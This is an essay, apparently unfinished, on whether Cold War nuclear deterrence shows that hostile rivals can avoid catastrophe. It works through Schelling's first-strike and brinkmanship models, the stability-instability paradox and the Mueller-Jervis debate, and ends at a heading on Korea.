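# Does the Cold War show that mutually deterred rivals can avoid catastrophe? The evidence, and what it implies for escalation with advanced technology

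## The nuclear stand-off and the argument drawn from it

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, each with its allies, from the late 1940s until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. For much of that time, each country could have destroyed the other within hours. Neither did, and they never fought a full-scale war against each other. Many people see this as evidence that hostile states can coexist for a long time despite having the means to destroy each other, and some now extend the lesson to rivals armed with advanced artificial intelligence. How widely the lesson applies depends partly on the details of what happened.

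### From the American monopoly to the Soviet collapse

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no other country had the weapon for four years. Two months after the bombings, George Orwell guessed that two or three giant states would threaten each other with atomic war but never risk it, and that a chronic half-war would replace large-scale wars. He called this a "cold war", according to *The Lethal Crescent*, The Nation's review of Paul Chamberlin's history of the period.

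The American monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. An American military plane on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska picked up traces of the explosion a few days later, and President Harry Truman told the public on 23 September. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that American intelligence had thought a Soviet bomb possible by mid-1950 but unlikely before mid-1953. The director of the CIA argued that an error of a few months was no surprise, but some members of Congress disagreed.

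In the 1950s both countries built thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, which use an atomic explosion to set off a far larger one. The United States tested its first in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. At first the Soviet Union had no good way to deliver a nuclear bomb to American cities. By 1955 its jet bombers could strike the heart of North America, according to a US Air Force account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, and from 1957 its engineers made faster progress with missiles than the Americans had expected. A bomber needs hours to cross between the two countries, while an intercontinental missile needs about thirty minutes. Around 1960 the US Navy began to send missile submarines to sea, where an enemy could hardly find them.

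The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two governments close to war and showed how badly they communicated. American officials needed more than twelve hours to receive and translate a 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and by then he had sent another, as Barbara Maranzani recounts on History.com. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct "hotline" between the two governments. Their *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) on the link lists the dangers they had in mind as accident, miscalculation and surprise attack, and a threat of retaliation can prevent only the last of these.

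Treaties followed slowly. A 1972 agreement restricted defences against missiles, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of ground-launched missiles, and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, came in 1991 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*). In *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, the Federation of American Scientists' regularly updated count, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate that the world total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and that most of the reduction since then happened in the 1990s. So the world's stockpile grew for nearly the whole of the stand-off, and the deep cuts came when the rivalry was ending or over.

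Communist governments across Eastern Europe fell in 1989, hard-liners in Moscow tried and failed to seize power in August 1991, and in December of that year the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared the Soviet Union dissolved. One of the two rivals had ceased to exist without a war between them. A later section covers why it collapsed.

The nuclear arsenals have outlasted the Cold War. Kristensen and his co-authors estimate that nine countries held about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, about 86 percent of them owned by the United States and Russia. They also estimate that about 2,100 American, Russian, British and French warheads were ready for use at short notice. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States had not answered a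 Russian offer to keep to the treaty's central limits informally. Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, and DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that a Kremlin spokesman complained they should have started "yesterday". The leaders of Russia, China and the United States met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Blinova (2026), writing for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* that they repeated a formula from the 1980s, that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

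### The basic terms

*Deterrence* means preventing an action by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, set out the American version in a San Francisco speech, *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967). He calculated that 400 one-megaton weapons delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. The American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. A Soviet leader who believed those figures, and believed that an American president would act on them, had nothing to gain from attacking. McNamara insisted that the capability had to be real and that the enemy also had to be convinced that the US would use it.

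One side could try to escape this trap with a *first strike*, an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they can fire. In 1967 a Soviet first strike would have had to hit 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground launchers and some 600 bombers, about 40 percent of them on high alert. It would also have had to find 41 Polaris submarines, most of them under the sea at any moment, which carried 656 launchers in total. The submarines are the standard example of a *second-strike capability*, the ability to survive a first strike and still devastate the attacker. McNamara did not think the Soviet Union was seriously trying to acquire a first-strike capability, but he considered the question in a sense irrelevant, because the United States would keep enough surviving forces to retaliate whatever Moscow intended.

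When both rivals have a second-strike capability, neither can win by attacking. This condition is called *mutual assured destruction*, or MAD. The two superpowers were in this position in the 1970s, for example, when either could have ruined the other's cities even after losing most of its own missiles. The American strategist Donald Brennan coined the phrase in the 1960s, choosing it for its acronym to mock a policy he thought irrational.

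MAD describes each side's ability to destroy the other, while *crisis stability* is the degree to which neither side gains by striking first when war seems close. If both countries keep all their bombers on a few open airfields, whoever attacks first destroys the other's planes on the ground, so each has a reason to hurry and knows that the other does too. Putting the weapons in submarines mostly removes that reason. In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara wrote that deterrence had to work even in a crisis in which the alternatives to nuclear war looked bad enough to push a government into it. He also noted that the Soviets seemed to regard American forces as a potential first-strike threat, just as the Americans regarded Soviet forces, so weapons that one government bought as insurance looked to the other like preparations for an attack.

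*Escalation* is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Leaders may choose it, cause it by accident or fail to foresee it. If shooting on the road to Berlin had grown into a war across Germany, and then into a nuclear exchange, that would have been escalation. *Polarity* is the number of leading powers in the international system. The Cold War was bipolar, with two leading powers, while Europe in 1914 was multipolar, with several. The usual example of unipolarity is the period after 1991, when the United States was the only leading power.

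### A peace in a narrow sense

The American historian John Lewis Gaddis gave the period its lasting name in his 1986 essay *The Long Peace*. He wondered whether historians a century later might remember the era the way people now remember the European orders built by Metternich and Bismarck in the nineteenth century, as a rare stretch of calm among the great powers. "Long peace" here means the absence of a world war, or of full-scale war between the leading powers, since 1945.

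Gaddis knew that "peace" was a stretch. The political writer Eqbal Ahmad (1991), in a talk responding to him, objected much more strongly to the word. Ahmad cited an estimate of 21 million dead in the wars of 1945 to 1990, and counted a "limited" or "invisible" war every sixteen months. He mainly argued that these wars were part of how the superpower rivalry worked, because the superpowers fought in them, supplied arms for them, or used them to keep control of client states. If the wars were only incidental to the rivalry, it would be fair to set them aside and study the calm at the centre. But anyone who accepts Ahmad's argument cannot credit the stand-off with the quiet in Europe without also counting the killing elsewhere against it.

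Chamberlin's history, *The Cold War's Killing Fields*, supports Ahmad on the scale of the deaths. It attributes more than 20 million deaths to conflicts related to the Cold War, according to The Nation's review, and places seven in ten of the period's war deaths in an arc running from Lebanon through Southeast Asia to Korea. The NDU Press review (2019) gives 14 million, which is the figure for the Asian arc (seven-tenths of 20 million). It is more doubtful that the superpowers were responsible for all of these deaths. Korean leaders started the Korean War, for instance, though Stalin and Mao approved the invasion and outside armies made the war far more destructive.

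The Korean War also complicates the idea of a long peace. American and Chinese troops fought each other directly in a war that killed more than 3 million people, and Soviet pilots secretly flew against American ones. If China counts as a great power, the long peace began in 1953. But China had no nuclear weapons until 1964, so the war was not a failure of *mutual* deterrence. The history supports only a modest claim, that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly and at full scale once both had nuclear weapons.

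### The optimistic argument

People draw a much larger conclusion from that fact, often without spelling out the steps. The argument has five premises, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

1. *The rivals fought no direct full-scale war.* The historical record settles this, with the qualifications about Korea just given.
2. *Mutual deterrence was the reason.* This is a claim about cause. It calls for theory, to say when deterrence ought to work, and for archives and comparisons, to test it against other explanations of the peace.
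3. *The outcome was robust and not lucky.* The evidence here consists of near misses (incidents that could plausibly have led to nuclear use), statistics on how often great wars occur, and attempts to estimate the yearly risk.
4. *It would hold with more than two rivals.* Here the useful cases are other nuclear rivalries, such as that of India and Pakistan, and past changes in the number of leading powers.
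5. *It would hold for other technologies.* No historical case covers this directly. The evidence comes from simulated crises and from comparing the new technology with nuclear weapons. Can a state's forces survive an attack? Can each side see what the other has?

A person can accept the historical record and still reject the conclusions drawn from it. Doubts about the premises also compound. Someone who takes the absence of war as certain, and gives each of the four later premises an 80 percent chance of being true if the ones before it are, should put the chance that all five hold at about 41 percent (0.8⁴). A low figure would mean that the Cold War gives less reassurance than it first seems to, not that catastrophe is coming. Any confidence about new rivals would then have to come from somewhere else.

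The causal premise and the robustness premise are easy to confuse, because a cause can be real and still unreliable. A seat belt may be the reason a driver survived one crash without guaranteeing survival in the next. Panellists at the Council on Foreign Relations discussed a version of this problem when they considered whether the Cold War stayed cold because of structure, such as nuclear weapons and bipolarity, or because of the choices of particular leaders. If structure was the main cause, a similar structure should protect other rivals. But if the peace depended on who was in office, different leaders with the same weapons might not have kept it.

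The evidence also covers less time than "four decades" suggests. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 42 years before it collapsed, but its bombers could reach the American heartland for only the last 36 of those years. Mutual assured destruction in the strict sense, with a secure second-strike capability on both sides, dates from some time in the 1960s, which leaves 25 or 30 years relevant to the argument. The earlier years were different and perhaps more dangerous, since one side was far ahead and could at least imagine a successful first strike.

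### Possible, probable, indefinite

The argument's conclusion is also ambiguous. "Rivals can avoid catastrophe" may mean that avoiding it is possible, that it is likely, or that it can continue indefinitely. One case of survival proves only that it is possible, which is the weakest of the three claims. That was still worth learning, since many serious people in the 1940s and 1950s expected a nuclear war.

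If the chance of nuclear war between the superpowers had been 1 percent every year, the chance of avoiding one for 42 years would have been 0.99^42, or about 66 percent. At 2 percent a year, it would have been about 43 percent, so survival would still not have been surprising. Survival alone is therefore consistent with both a safe world and a fairly dangerous one. Over 300 years, a 1 percent annual risk would leave only about a 5 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war.

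If the yearly risk of war stays fixed at any level above zero, the chance of avoiding war forever is zero. Avoiding it indefinitely is possible only if the risk keeps falling, and falls fast enough. For example, if the risk began at 1 percent a year and halved every decade, the chance of never having a war would be about 82 percent. Claiming that rivals can avoid war permanently therefore requires evidence that the risk will keep falling, such as better warning systems, fewer quarrels and treaties that last.

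Gaddis, whose phrase the optimists borrowed, did not make that claim. He wrote that one should be "exceedingly wary" of predicting how long the stability would continue, and listed miscalculation, accident, incompetent leaders and the quarrels of third parties among the things that might end it. He thought the decline of one of the two powers was a more probable danger, because a state that sees itself declining may act erratically or even desperately. Five years later the Soviet Union went through such a decline without a war. But that is only one case, and the next declining power may not have a leader who is willing to let an empire go.

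## What deterrence theory predicts, and under which conditions

To judge whether deterrence explains the long peace, we need to know when it should work. Two rivals that can destroy each other have a reason to hold back, but in some circumstances the same weapons give them a reason to strike first. American strategists developed most of this theory in the late 1950s and early 1960s, when many of them feared that the rivalry with the Soviet Union would end in war.

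### The reciprocal fear of attack

The American economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two players who both understand their predicament could still reason their way into a war. He later included the analysis in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). The analysis opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and so either may fire in self-defence at someone who had no wish to fire.

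Suppose a country must choose between striking first and waiting. It loses nothing if peace holds, L₁ in a war it starts, and L₂ in a war its rival starts. If it waits, the rival strikes with probability p, so its expected loss is p × L₂, compared with L₁ if it strikes first. Striking first therefore gives the smaller expected loss when p is greater than L₁/L₂.

Suppose again that two countries keep their bombers on open airfields, and that each would lose 30 million people in a war it started but 100 million in a war the enemy started. The threshold for striking first is then a 30 percent chance of an enemy attack. Leaders could think peace more than twice as likely as an attack and still expect to save lives by striking. With the weapons in submarines instead, the losses might be 95 million and 100 million, and striking first would save lives on average only if leaders were more than 95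 percent sure that an attack was coming. If striking first saved no lives at all, the threshold would be 100 percent, and even leaders who were certain of an attack would have no reason to strike first.

Doubling both losses in the example leaves the threshold unchanged, so more destructive weapons do not by themselves make a crisis more stable. Schelling's more general test compares the odds of an enemy attack with the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from waiting by mistake. In the example, those two losses are L₁ and L₂ − L₁, so the test gives the same threshold.

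Schelling found that when two rivals act on pure calculation, their suspicions of each other either leave the original risks unchanged or make war certain, with no gradual build-up. In his main example, a successful surprise attack is worth half as much to a country as peace, and each side has a known chance of attacking even when it should not, perhaps because its leaders are irrational or somebody makes a mistake. A country then chooses to attack if its rival's chance of attacking is above 50 percent. If the chance is 20 percent on each side, both choose to wait, and fear adds nothing to the risk. If it is 80 percent for one country and 20 percent for the other, the second attacks to forestall the first, and the first, foreseeing this, attacks too.

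The gradual spiral appears when fear makes people more likely to attack out of nervousness rather than by deliberate choice. Suppose each government would have a 5 percent chance of attacking without any fear of the other, and each percentage point in the other side's chance of attacking adds half a point to its own. The two chances settle at 10 percent each, which is 5/(1 − 0.5). If each point adds 0.85 of a point, they settle at about 33 percent. That exceeds the 30 percent threshold for the countries with bombers on open airfields, so a deliberate attack now makes sense to both of them. If each point adds a full point or more, the fear keeps growing until one side attacks.

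Calm governments can get into the same spiral through their warning systems. An operator can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and for a given system, rules that make one error rarer make the other more common. A government that grows more worried will accept weaker evidence before it launches. That raises the chance that it launches on a false alarm, which gives its rival good reason to accept weaker evidence too. In Schelling's model, both sides would be better off if they agreed to require stronger evidence. If they were equally likely to attack on purpose and had to have identical systems, they would do best with no warning systems at all. But they would struggle to enforce an agreement to require stronger evidence, because inspectors can see radar stations but not the orders about when to act on a warning.

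### What a first strike would have to win

A government might also attack because it hopes to gain something. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sets out the calculation for a nuclear stand-off, as a contrast to a race for advanced AI in which, Tan argues, the size of the possible disaster deters nobody. Let V be the value of disarming the enemy, and π the chance that a first strike does so before the enemy can retaliate. D is the cost of retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the cost of the attack itself. On average the attacker gets πV − (1 − π)D − I. A country that waits survives and gains nothing, so waiting is worth about zero. Attacking pays only if the prize is larger than

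V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If retaliation would cost 1,000 and the attack itself 10, in whatever units one likes, the prize needed is as follows.

| Chance of disarming the enemy (π) | Prize needed (V*) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 122 |
| 0.5 | 1,020 |
| 0.1 | 9,100 |

If an attack has a 90 percent chance of success, a prize worth about an eighth of the damage from retaliation is enough to justify it. At 10 percent, the prize has to be worth nine times that damage, and it is hard to think of a political goal that valuable.

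The figures also show why strategists cared so much about survivable weapons. At π = 0.9, doubling the damage from retaliation raises the prize needed from 122 to 233. Cutting π to 0.5 instead raises the prize needed more than eightfold. A state that wants to deter a first strike should usually spend money on hiding and protecting its existing weapons before building bigger ones.

The weak point is the assumption that waiting costs nothing. Suppose leaders think there is a 40 percent chance that the enemy will strike, and that this would also cost them 1,000. Waiting now has an expected cost of 400, and the prize needed to justify an attack at π = 0.5 falls from 1,020 to 220. At π = 0.9 it falls below zero, so they would attack even with nothing to win. Greed and fear are separate motives in the two models, but a real government can have both, and together they may be enough to make it attack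 even if each is weak.

Schelling reached some conclusions that sounded perverse. He argued that measures against surprise attack should protect weapons before people, since an enemy has little reason to strike first at forces that will survive. He called a missile that can only kill civilians "profoundly defensive", because its owner gains nothing by firing first, whereas a missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles tempts its owner to do so. He also showed that a treaty limiting missiles might be safer with a higher limit. Suppose each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one enemy missile, and the victim needs 100 survivors to retaliate. To prevent retaliation, the attacker needs just over 200 missiles if the victim has 200, more than 800 if it has 400, and more than 2,400 if it has 800. Cheating on the treaty therefore gets harder as the limit rises. Schelling added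 that this picture was far too simple to justify an arms race. The argument would also fail if one attacking missile could destroy several others.

The introduction printed with Schelling's magazine essay *Meteors, Mischief, and War* described the practical aim as forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

### Brinkmanship

When both sides have secure forces, some threats become harder to believe. All-out war would ruin both countries, so the Soviets might not believe an American threat to start one over West Berlin. They could reason that once they had taken the city, an American president would accept its loss rather than start a war that would also destroy Chicago.

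Schelling's answer was a threat that the threatener does not fully control, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". Nobody believes a man in a rowing boat who says he will drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows. But if he rocks the boat so that it might tip over, the companion has a reason to row. *Brinkmanship* is the same tactic between states. A government deliberately creates a risk of war that neither side fully controls, and the risk lasts until one side gives way. Schelling compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, where a person may slip despite trying not to and drag down the adversary roped to him.

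A small military force can deter an enemy it could not defeat by creating a risk of wider war. An American column on the road to Berlin could not have beaten the Soviet armies around the city, but it could have started a fight that neither government was sure it could stop. Schelling described the Western forces in Europe as a series of trip wires, each with some chance of setting off a general war, with the daily chance rising as the enemy moved from one wire to the next. He thought the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky.

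In such a crisis the two sides compete over who will bear more risk. Suppose that each side counts nuclear war as a loss of 1,000, that backing down over Berlin would be a loss of 50 for the Americans and 30 for the Soviets, and that each week of crisis carries a 1 percent chance of war. If each government decides beforehand how much risk the city is worth, the Americans will accept a total of 5 percent and the Soviets 3 percent, so the Soviets give way after about three weeks. The number of missiles on each side doesn't affect this outcome, as long as both can retaliate. If both governments had known these figures at the start, the Soviets could have backed down at once and nobody would have run any risk. Crises last because governments do not know each other's limits and have reason to exaggerate their own. Robert Powell, an American political scientist, formalised brinkmanship using game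 theory in work that Tan dates to 1988 and 1990.

This kind of deterrence therefore requires some danger, because a government that removed every chance of uncontrolled escalation would also remove the threat. Schelling wrote that a side in danger of losing a limited war might want to keep the risk of all-out war moderate but above zero. But the risk accumulates over repeated crises. If ten crises each carry a 3 percent chance of war, the chance that at least one ends in war is about 26 percent.

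He also warned that if the Soviets provoked a crisis and no war followed, they would have little reason to revise their original estimate of the risk, just as a person who survives one round of Russian roulette shouldn't conclude that the game is safe. Likewise, the peaceful end of the Berlin and Cuban crises gives little reason to lower estimates of how dangerous they were.

### The stability-instability paradox

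Brinkmanship deters small conflicts by making leaders fear that they will escalate. If leaders become confident that a small conflict will stay small, they have less reason to avoid one. Safety from all-out nuclear war can therefore encourage smaller conflicts. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder described this effect, known as the *stability-instability paradox*, in 1965.

Making limited wars less likely to turn nuclear can raise the overall risk of nuclear war, because governments may then fight more of them. Suppose a government could gain 20 from a limited war and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If the limited war has a 5 percent chance of turning nuclear, the expected loss is 50, so the government does not fight. If better communications and safer weapons cut that chance to 1 percent, the expected loss is only 10 and the war looks worthwhile. If the government then fights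 ten such wars, the chance that at least one turns nuclear is almost 10 percent, whereas at 5 percent per war it would have fought none and faced no risk of this kind.

The total nuclear risk could easily fall instead. If the chance of escalation dropped to 0.01 percent per war, ten wars would carry a total nuclear risk of only 0.1 percent, though the wars themselves would still kill people. The outcome depends on how strongly leaders respond to the reduced danger, and we can't work that out from theory alone.

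The paradox is one possible explanation for the wars that Eqbal Ahmad cited against the phrase "long peace", but civil wars and the end of colonial rule would have caused much bloodshed anyway. Scholars have also applied the paradox to other nuclear rivals, such as India and Pakistan in their 1999 war over Kargil.

Schelling's and Snyder's accounts predict different things about limited wars, mostly because they differ on whether leaders can keep such wars from growing. If leaders can do so reliably, nuclear weapons should deter nuclear attacks and not much else. If they can't, the weapons should also discourage small wars, but with an occasional risk of catastrophe.

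### Schelling's two kinds of advice

Schelling wanted to make nuclear forces safe from surprise attack and also to use the fear of war as a bargaining tool. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) argues that these aims were often at odds. Around the time of the 1961 Berlin crisis, Schelling was writing a book with Morton Halperin on how arms control could help the superpowers avoid a war that neither wanted. That July, President John F. Kennedy read a Schelling memo on what to do with nuclear weapons if fighting broke out over Berlin.

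Schelling's memo urged the United States to plan for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining", in which destroying the target was incidental to the message. He thought a threat of all-out nuclear attack would not be credible, and he rejected using nuclear weapons to win the battle because he thought it would lead to either a pause or general war. Gavin takes this to include readiness to fire a demonstration shot at Soviet territory. This would presumably come only after Western forces had begun to lose the conventional fight, though Schelling does not say so in the memo. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, noted that the memo had made a "deep impression" on the president.

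Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official under Kennedy, called the idea "a mug's game" in a 1983 interview. If the Americans used 3 weapons, he said, the Soviets might use 6, the Americans would answer with 12, and sooner or later somebody would decide to seek the advantages of a first strike.

Nitze's objection is strong, and the model of mutual fear shows that it is strongest when the threshold for striking first is low. A demonstration shot raises each side's estimate of p, the chance that the other is about to attack. If both have secure forces and a threshold of 95 percent, p can rise from 5 to 50 percent without giving either a reason to strike first. With a threshold of 30 percent, the same rise starts a war. The balance in the early 1960s was closer to the second case. Gavin describes the American lead in strategic nuclear weapons in 1963 as overwhelming and potentially usable. American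 leaders could therefore imagine a successful first strike, and Soviet leaders could imagine that they were doing so. Schelling gave his advice at one of the worst times to follow it, although the obvious alternatives were to make a threat that nobody believed or to accept defeat.

Gavin traces the contradiction to American commitments abroad. A secure retaliatory force would have been enough to deter an attack on the United States itself. But the United States had also promised to defend Western Europe against larger conventional armies, and it wanted West Germany to feel protected enough not to build its own bomb. To make that promise believable, it planned to strike Soviet nuclear forces early, which a worried Soviet general would also have expected from a country preparing a first strike.

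Gavin also criticises the strategists' reading of history. They saw Pearl Harbor as an attack that came without warning and the First World War as a conflict that mobilisation timetables forced on unwilling governments. Most historians now think that the war of 1914 came from deliberate political choices, and American leaders in 1941 knew that their demands on Japan made war very likely. Gavin concludes that there is little historical evidence of wars starting by accident or surprise. This is a fair reason not to treat weapons as the main cause of war, but it applies less to nuclear rivals, because no government in 1914 had to decide within half an hour whether a radar signal was real.

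A stable balance did not reliably improve relations between the superpowers either. They reached an understanding over Germany in 1963, when the American lead was large. Détente, the relaxation of tensions between them, fell apart after the arms treaties of 1972 had supposedly made the balance stable. Gavin claims that politics mattered more than stability, not that stability caused the breakdown. This is compatible with the models, which cover reasons to shoot first and not whether rivals are on good terms.

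### What the models need

Deterrence theory's reassuring results hold only under certain conditions. A rivalry should meet at least five of them before anyone relies on it to stay peaceful.

*Survivable forces* come first, because they push L₁/L₂ towards 1 and π towards 0. A force's deterrent value depends on how many weapons would survive an attack. Schelling pointed out that 200 bombers that are safe on the ground may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 percent chance of surviving.

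Survivable forces deter only if the enemy knows about them, so the rivals also need *known capabilities*. If a first strike has a 10 percent chance of success but the attacker believes the chance is 90 percent, a prize of 122 will seem large enough to justify attacking, when it would actually take a prize of 9,100. Each government also benefits when its rival can see that it is not preparing an attack. Schelling thought this was the new idea in President Dwight Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal for aerial inspection. But complete openness would make submarines vulnerable, because they are secure only while rivals cannot locate them.

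The models also assume *identifiable attackers*, since they have two players and each knows whom to blame. If the victim had a 50 percent chance of identifying the attacker, and retaliated only when it succeeded, the prize needed at π = 0.1 would drop from 9,100 to 4,600. A third state could also try to provoke a war between the other two by staging an attack of unclear origin. Schelling credited Arthur Lee Burns of the Australian National University with an early analysis of this danger.

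Leaders need *time to decide*. In the calculations, they weigh the consequences of waiting and striking as if they had time to think, but a missile's half-hour flight leaves little, and checking the warning uses up part of it. Survivable forces help here too, because a government that can still retaliate after an attack does not have to act on a doubtful warning.

Finally, the models require *leaders in control of their forces*. A threat of retaliation has no effect on a faulty computer, and an officer acting alone may care less about the consequences than the government does. Schelling knew that even cool-headed governments lack full control, because a decision in a crisis can depend on who happens to be in the room or on an official with delegated authority. Brinkmanship is in tension with this condition because it works only when control is incomplete. A government that made an unintended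 war impossible, and convinced its rival of this, could no longer use the risk of one to defend a place like Berlin.

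## Did nuclear weapons keep the peace? The historical case

If nuclear weapons caused the long peace, then without them the United States and the Soviet Union, facing each other across a divided Germany, would eventually have fought. Nobody can observe a world without the bomb, so the historical argument is about how likely that war was.

### The case for the bomb

Gaddis gave nuclear weapons only part of the credit for the long peace. An essay on E-International Relations, a website for students of world politics, quotes his other reasons from his 1987 book. He thought that having only two leading powers encouraged caution. The two were far apart and barely depended on each other economically, so they had little to quarrel about directly. Reconnaissance satellites showed each side the other's forces in unprecedented detail, and each left the other's satellites alone although both could have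 attacked them. Their leaders also toned down their ideological aims. Khrushchev, for example, came to think that world revolution would do better by working within the existing international order than by overthrowing it.

These causes are not independent. Gaddis thought the bomb had helped moderate the ideologies, and the satellites mattered so much largely because there were missiles to count. Without the bomb, some of the other causes would therefore have been different too.

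In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) singled out two things that were new after 1945. There were only two great powers, and there were nuclear weapons. He argued that governments used to go to war carelessly. Britain and France, for example, blundered into the Crimean War in 1853 and 1854 because they expected to beat Russia easily. In his view, nuclear weapons remove that expectation, because a nuclear power is more likely to retaliate the more it stands to lose and the closer it comes to losing it. An attacker can safely hope only for small gains, which are not worth a war.

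Waltz added that a country able to retaliate has less need to seize territory for its own protection, and that rivals can judge each other's strength more reliably. The battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906, but a better American missile did not make a Soviet missile useless, because missiles do not have to fight each other. Waltz later called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace" in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990).

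Another American political scientist, Robert Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), traced the effect to the destruction a nuclear war would cause, which would be far greater than in any earlier war, would ruin both sides, and could happen within days or hours. Jervis also separated two meanings of winning. A country may end a war better off than it was before, or only better off than if it had given way. Britain and France did not gain from the Second World War, but they did much better than they would have under Nazi rule, so it made sense for them to fight. In an all-out nuclear war, neither side could win in either sense.

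### Mueller's case against

Jervis was replying to John Mueller's article *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, which appeared in the same 1988 issue of *International Security*. Mueller accepted that the peace was real but denied that the bomb explained it. He pointed out that crediting the bomb assumes there would otherwise have been a war, and he gave four reasons to doubt that.

Another deterrent to war was the memory of the Second World War, which had killed some 50 million people. Most who had lived through it were horrified by the thought of another. The American diplomat Averell Harriman, who did not admire Stalin, said in 1953 that Stalin had been determined to avoid another such war if he could.

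The memory of the First World War did not prevent the Second. Mueller attributes this to Germany, Japan and Italy still wanting territory in the 1930s. After 1945, the only countries able to start a world war were two satisfied victors, each dominant in its own sphere.

Soviet ideology also discouraged invasion. Soviet leaders expected capitalism to fall through revolution, and they mostly relied on subversion, diplomatic pressure, local uprisings and guerrilla war, to which nuclear weapons had little relevance. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that communists should hasten the struggle against capitalism by any means except war.

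Mueller's last reason was the fear of escalation, and the others depend on it. The governments that started the two world wars thought they could avoid long wars of attrition. After 1945, he argued, leaders believed that any direct clash could grow into another world war. Nuclear weapons made that prospect more frightening, but in his view even a conventional war on that scale was enough to deter leaders who were reasonably content with the status quo.

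The obvious objection is that the Soviet army would have overrun Western Europe. Winston Churchill said in 1950 that only the American bomb prevented it. Mueller found three doubtful assumptions behind this claim:

1. Soviet leaders thought Western Europe was a prize worth taking risks for.
2. The United States would have disarmed as much as it did after 1945 even without the bomb to rely on.
3. The Soviet army was strong enough to win quickly and overwhelmingly.

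Some evidence supports his doubts about Soviet strength. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, cited in the E-International Relations essay, found that American estimates in the late 1940s described the Red Army as poorly equipped, poorly trained and unable to supply a major offensive in Western Europe.

Mueller thought American industry would have deterred a Soviet attack even if all three assumptions were true. The Soviet Union might have taken Paris, but it could not have stopped American factories from mobilizing for war as they had after 1941. Stalin knew how much they could produce, because during the war the United States had sent him 409,526 trucks, 1,966 locomotives and 12,161 combat vehicles, more combat vehicles than Germany had in 1939. The United States still finished the war with over $90 billion in surplus war goods, when its national government spent about $60 billion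 a year. After a successful attack on Western Europe, the Soviet Union would have been in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, with large gains but no way to prevent a long war against a richer enemy.

Mueller called the stability of the postwar world "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. He accepted that nuclear weapons would make war less likely if a new Hitler came to power or an unprecedented crisis broke out in Central Europe, but he considered them extra insurance against events that had never been close to happening. He returned to the argument thirty years later in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (2018), which adds that sensible caution about the weapons had sometimes turned into near hysteria.

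### Jervis's answer

Jervis accepted much of this, including that both superpowers were basically satisfied and that Hitler had been exceptional in his willingness to risk an enormous war. But he argued that a government could still consider starting even a very bloody conventional war, because one side can come out ahead. The Second World War destroyed the German, Italian and Japanese regimes, but most people in those countries survived and many later prospered, and the Allies won. Jervis suggested that Soviet leaders may have thought the war was worth the losses, given how much power and prestige their country gained.

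Without nuclear weapons, governments would also have tried hard to find ways to win without heavy losses. Germany found one in 1939 and 1940, and Israel did in 1967. For many years most American officials believed that the Soviet Union could win a conventional war in Europe with few losses. If it had driven the Americans off the continent, the horror of the last war might have led them to make peace rather than fight another. The memory of that war, which Mueller argues helped keep the peace, would then have helped the attacker.

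This is a serious problem for Mueller. By his own account, leaders hold back when they believe a war will grow, and the men who started the two world wars did not believe theirs would. Without the bomb, Soviet and American leaders would have had to keep believing for 45 years that no new weapon or plan could make a war short. The bomb let them keep believing it however tanks and tactics changed, because the loser of a quick campaign could still destroy the winner's cities.

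Speed matters for a similar reason. A conventional war takes years to do its worst damage, so a government can enter one expecting to negotiate if it goes badly. It can't count on having that time in a nuclear war. During the Cuban crisis, Kennedy worried less about what Khrushchev intended than about a mistake by someone lower in the chain of command. When he heard that an American U-2 spy plane had strayed over the Soviet Union, he said there was "always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word".

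Jervis also pointed out that satisfied powers have fought each other. One state may be unable to make itself safer without making another less safe, and the two can then go to war even though neither wants more territory. Nuclear weapons reduce this danger, because a war that ruins both countries makes neither safer. But he did not think that a second-strike capability on both sides guarantees peace, because a strongly dissatisfied government may risk war anyway. He therefore doubted Waltz's view that new nuclear rivals would be as stable as the superpowers had been.

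### Korea as a test

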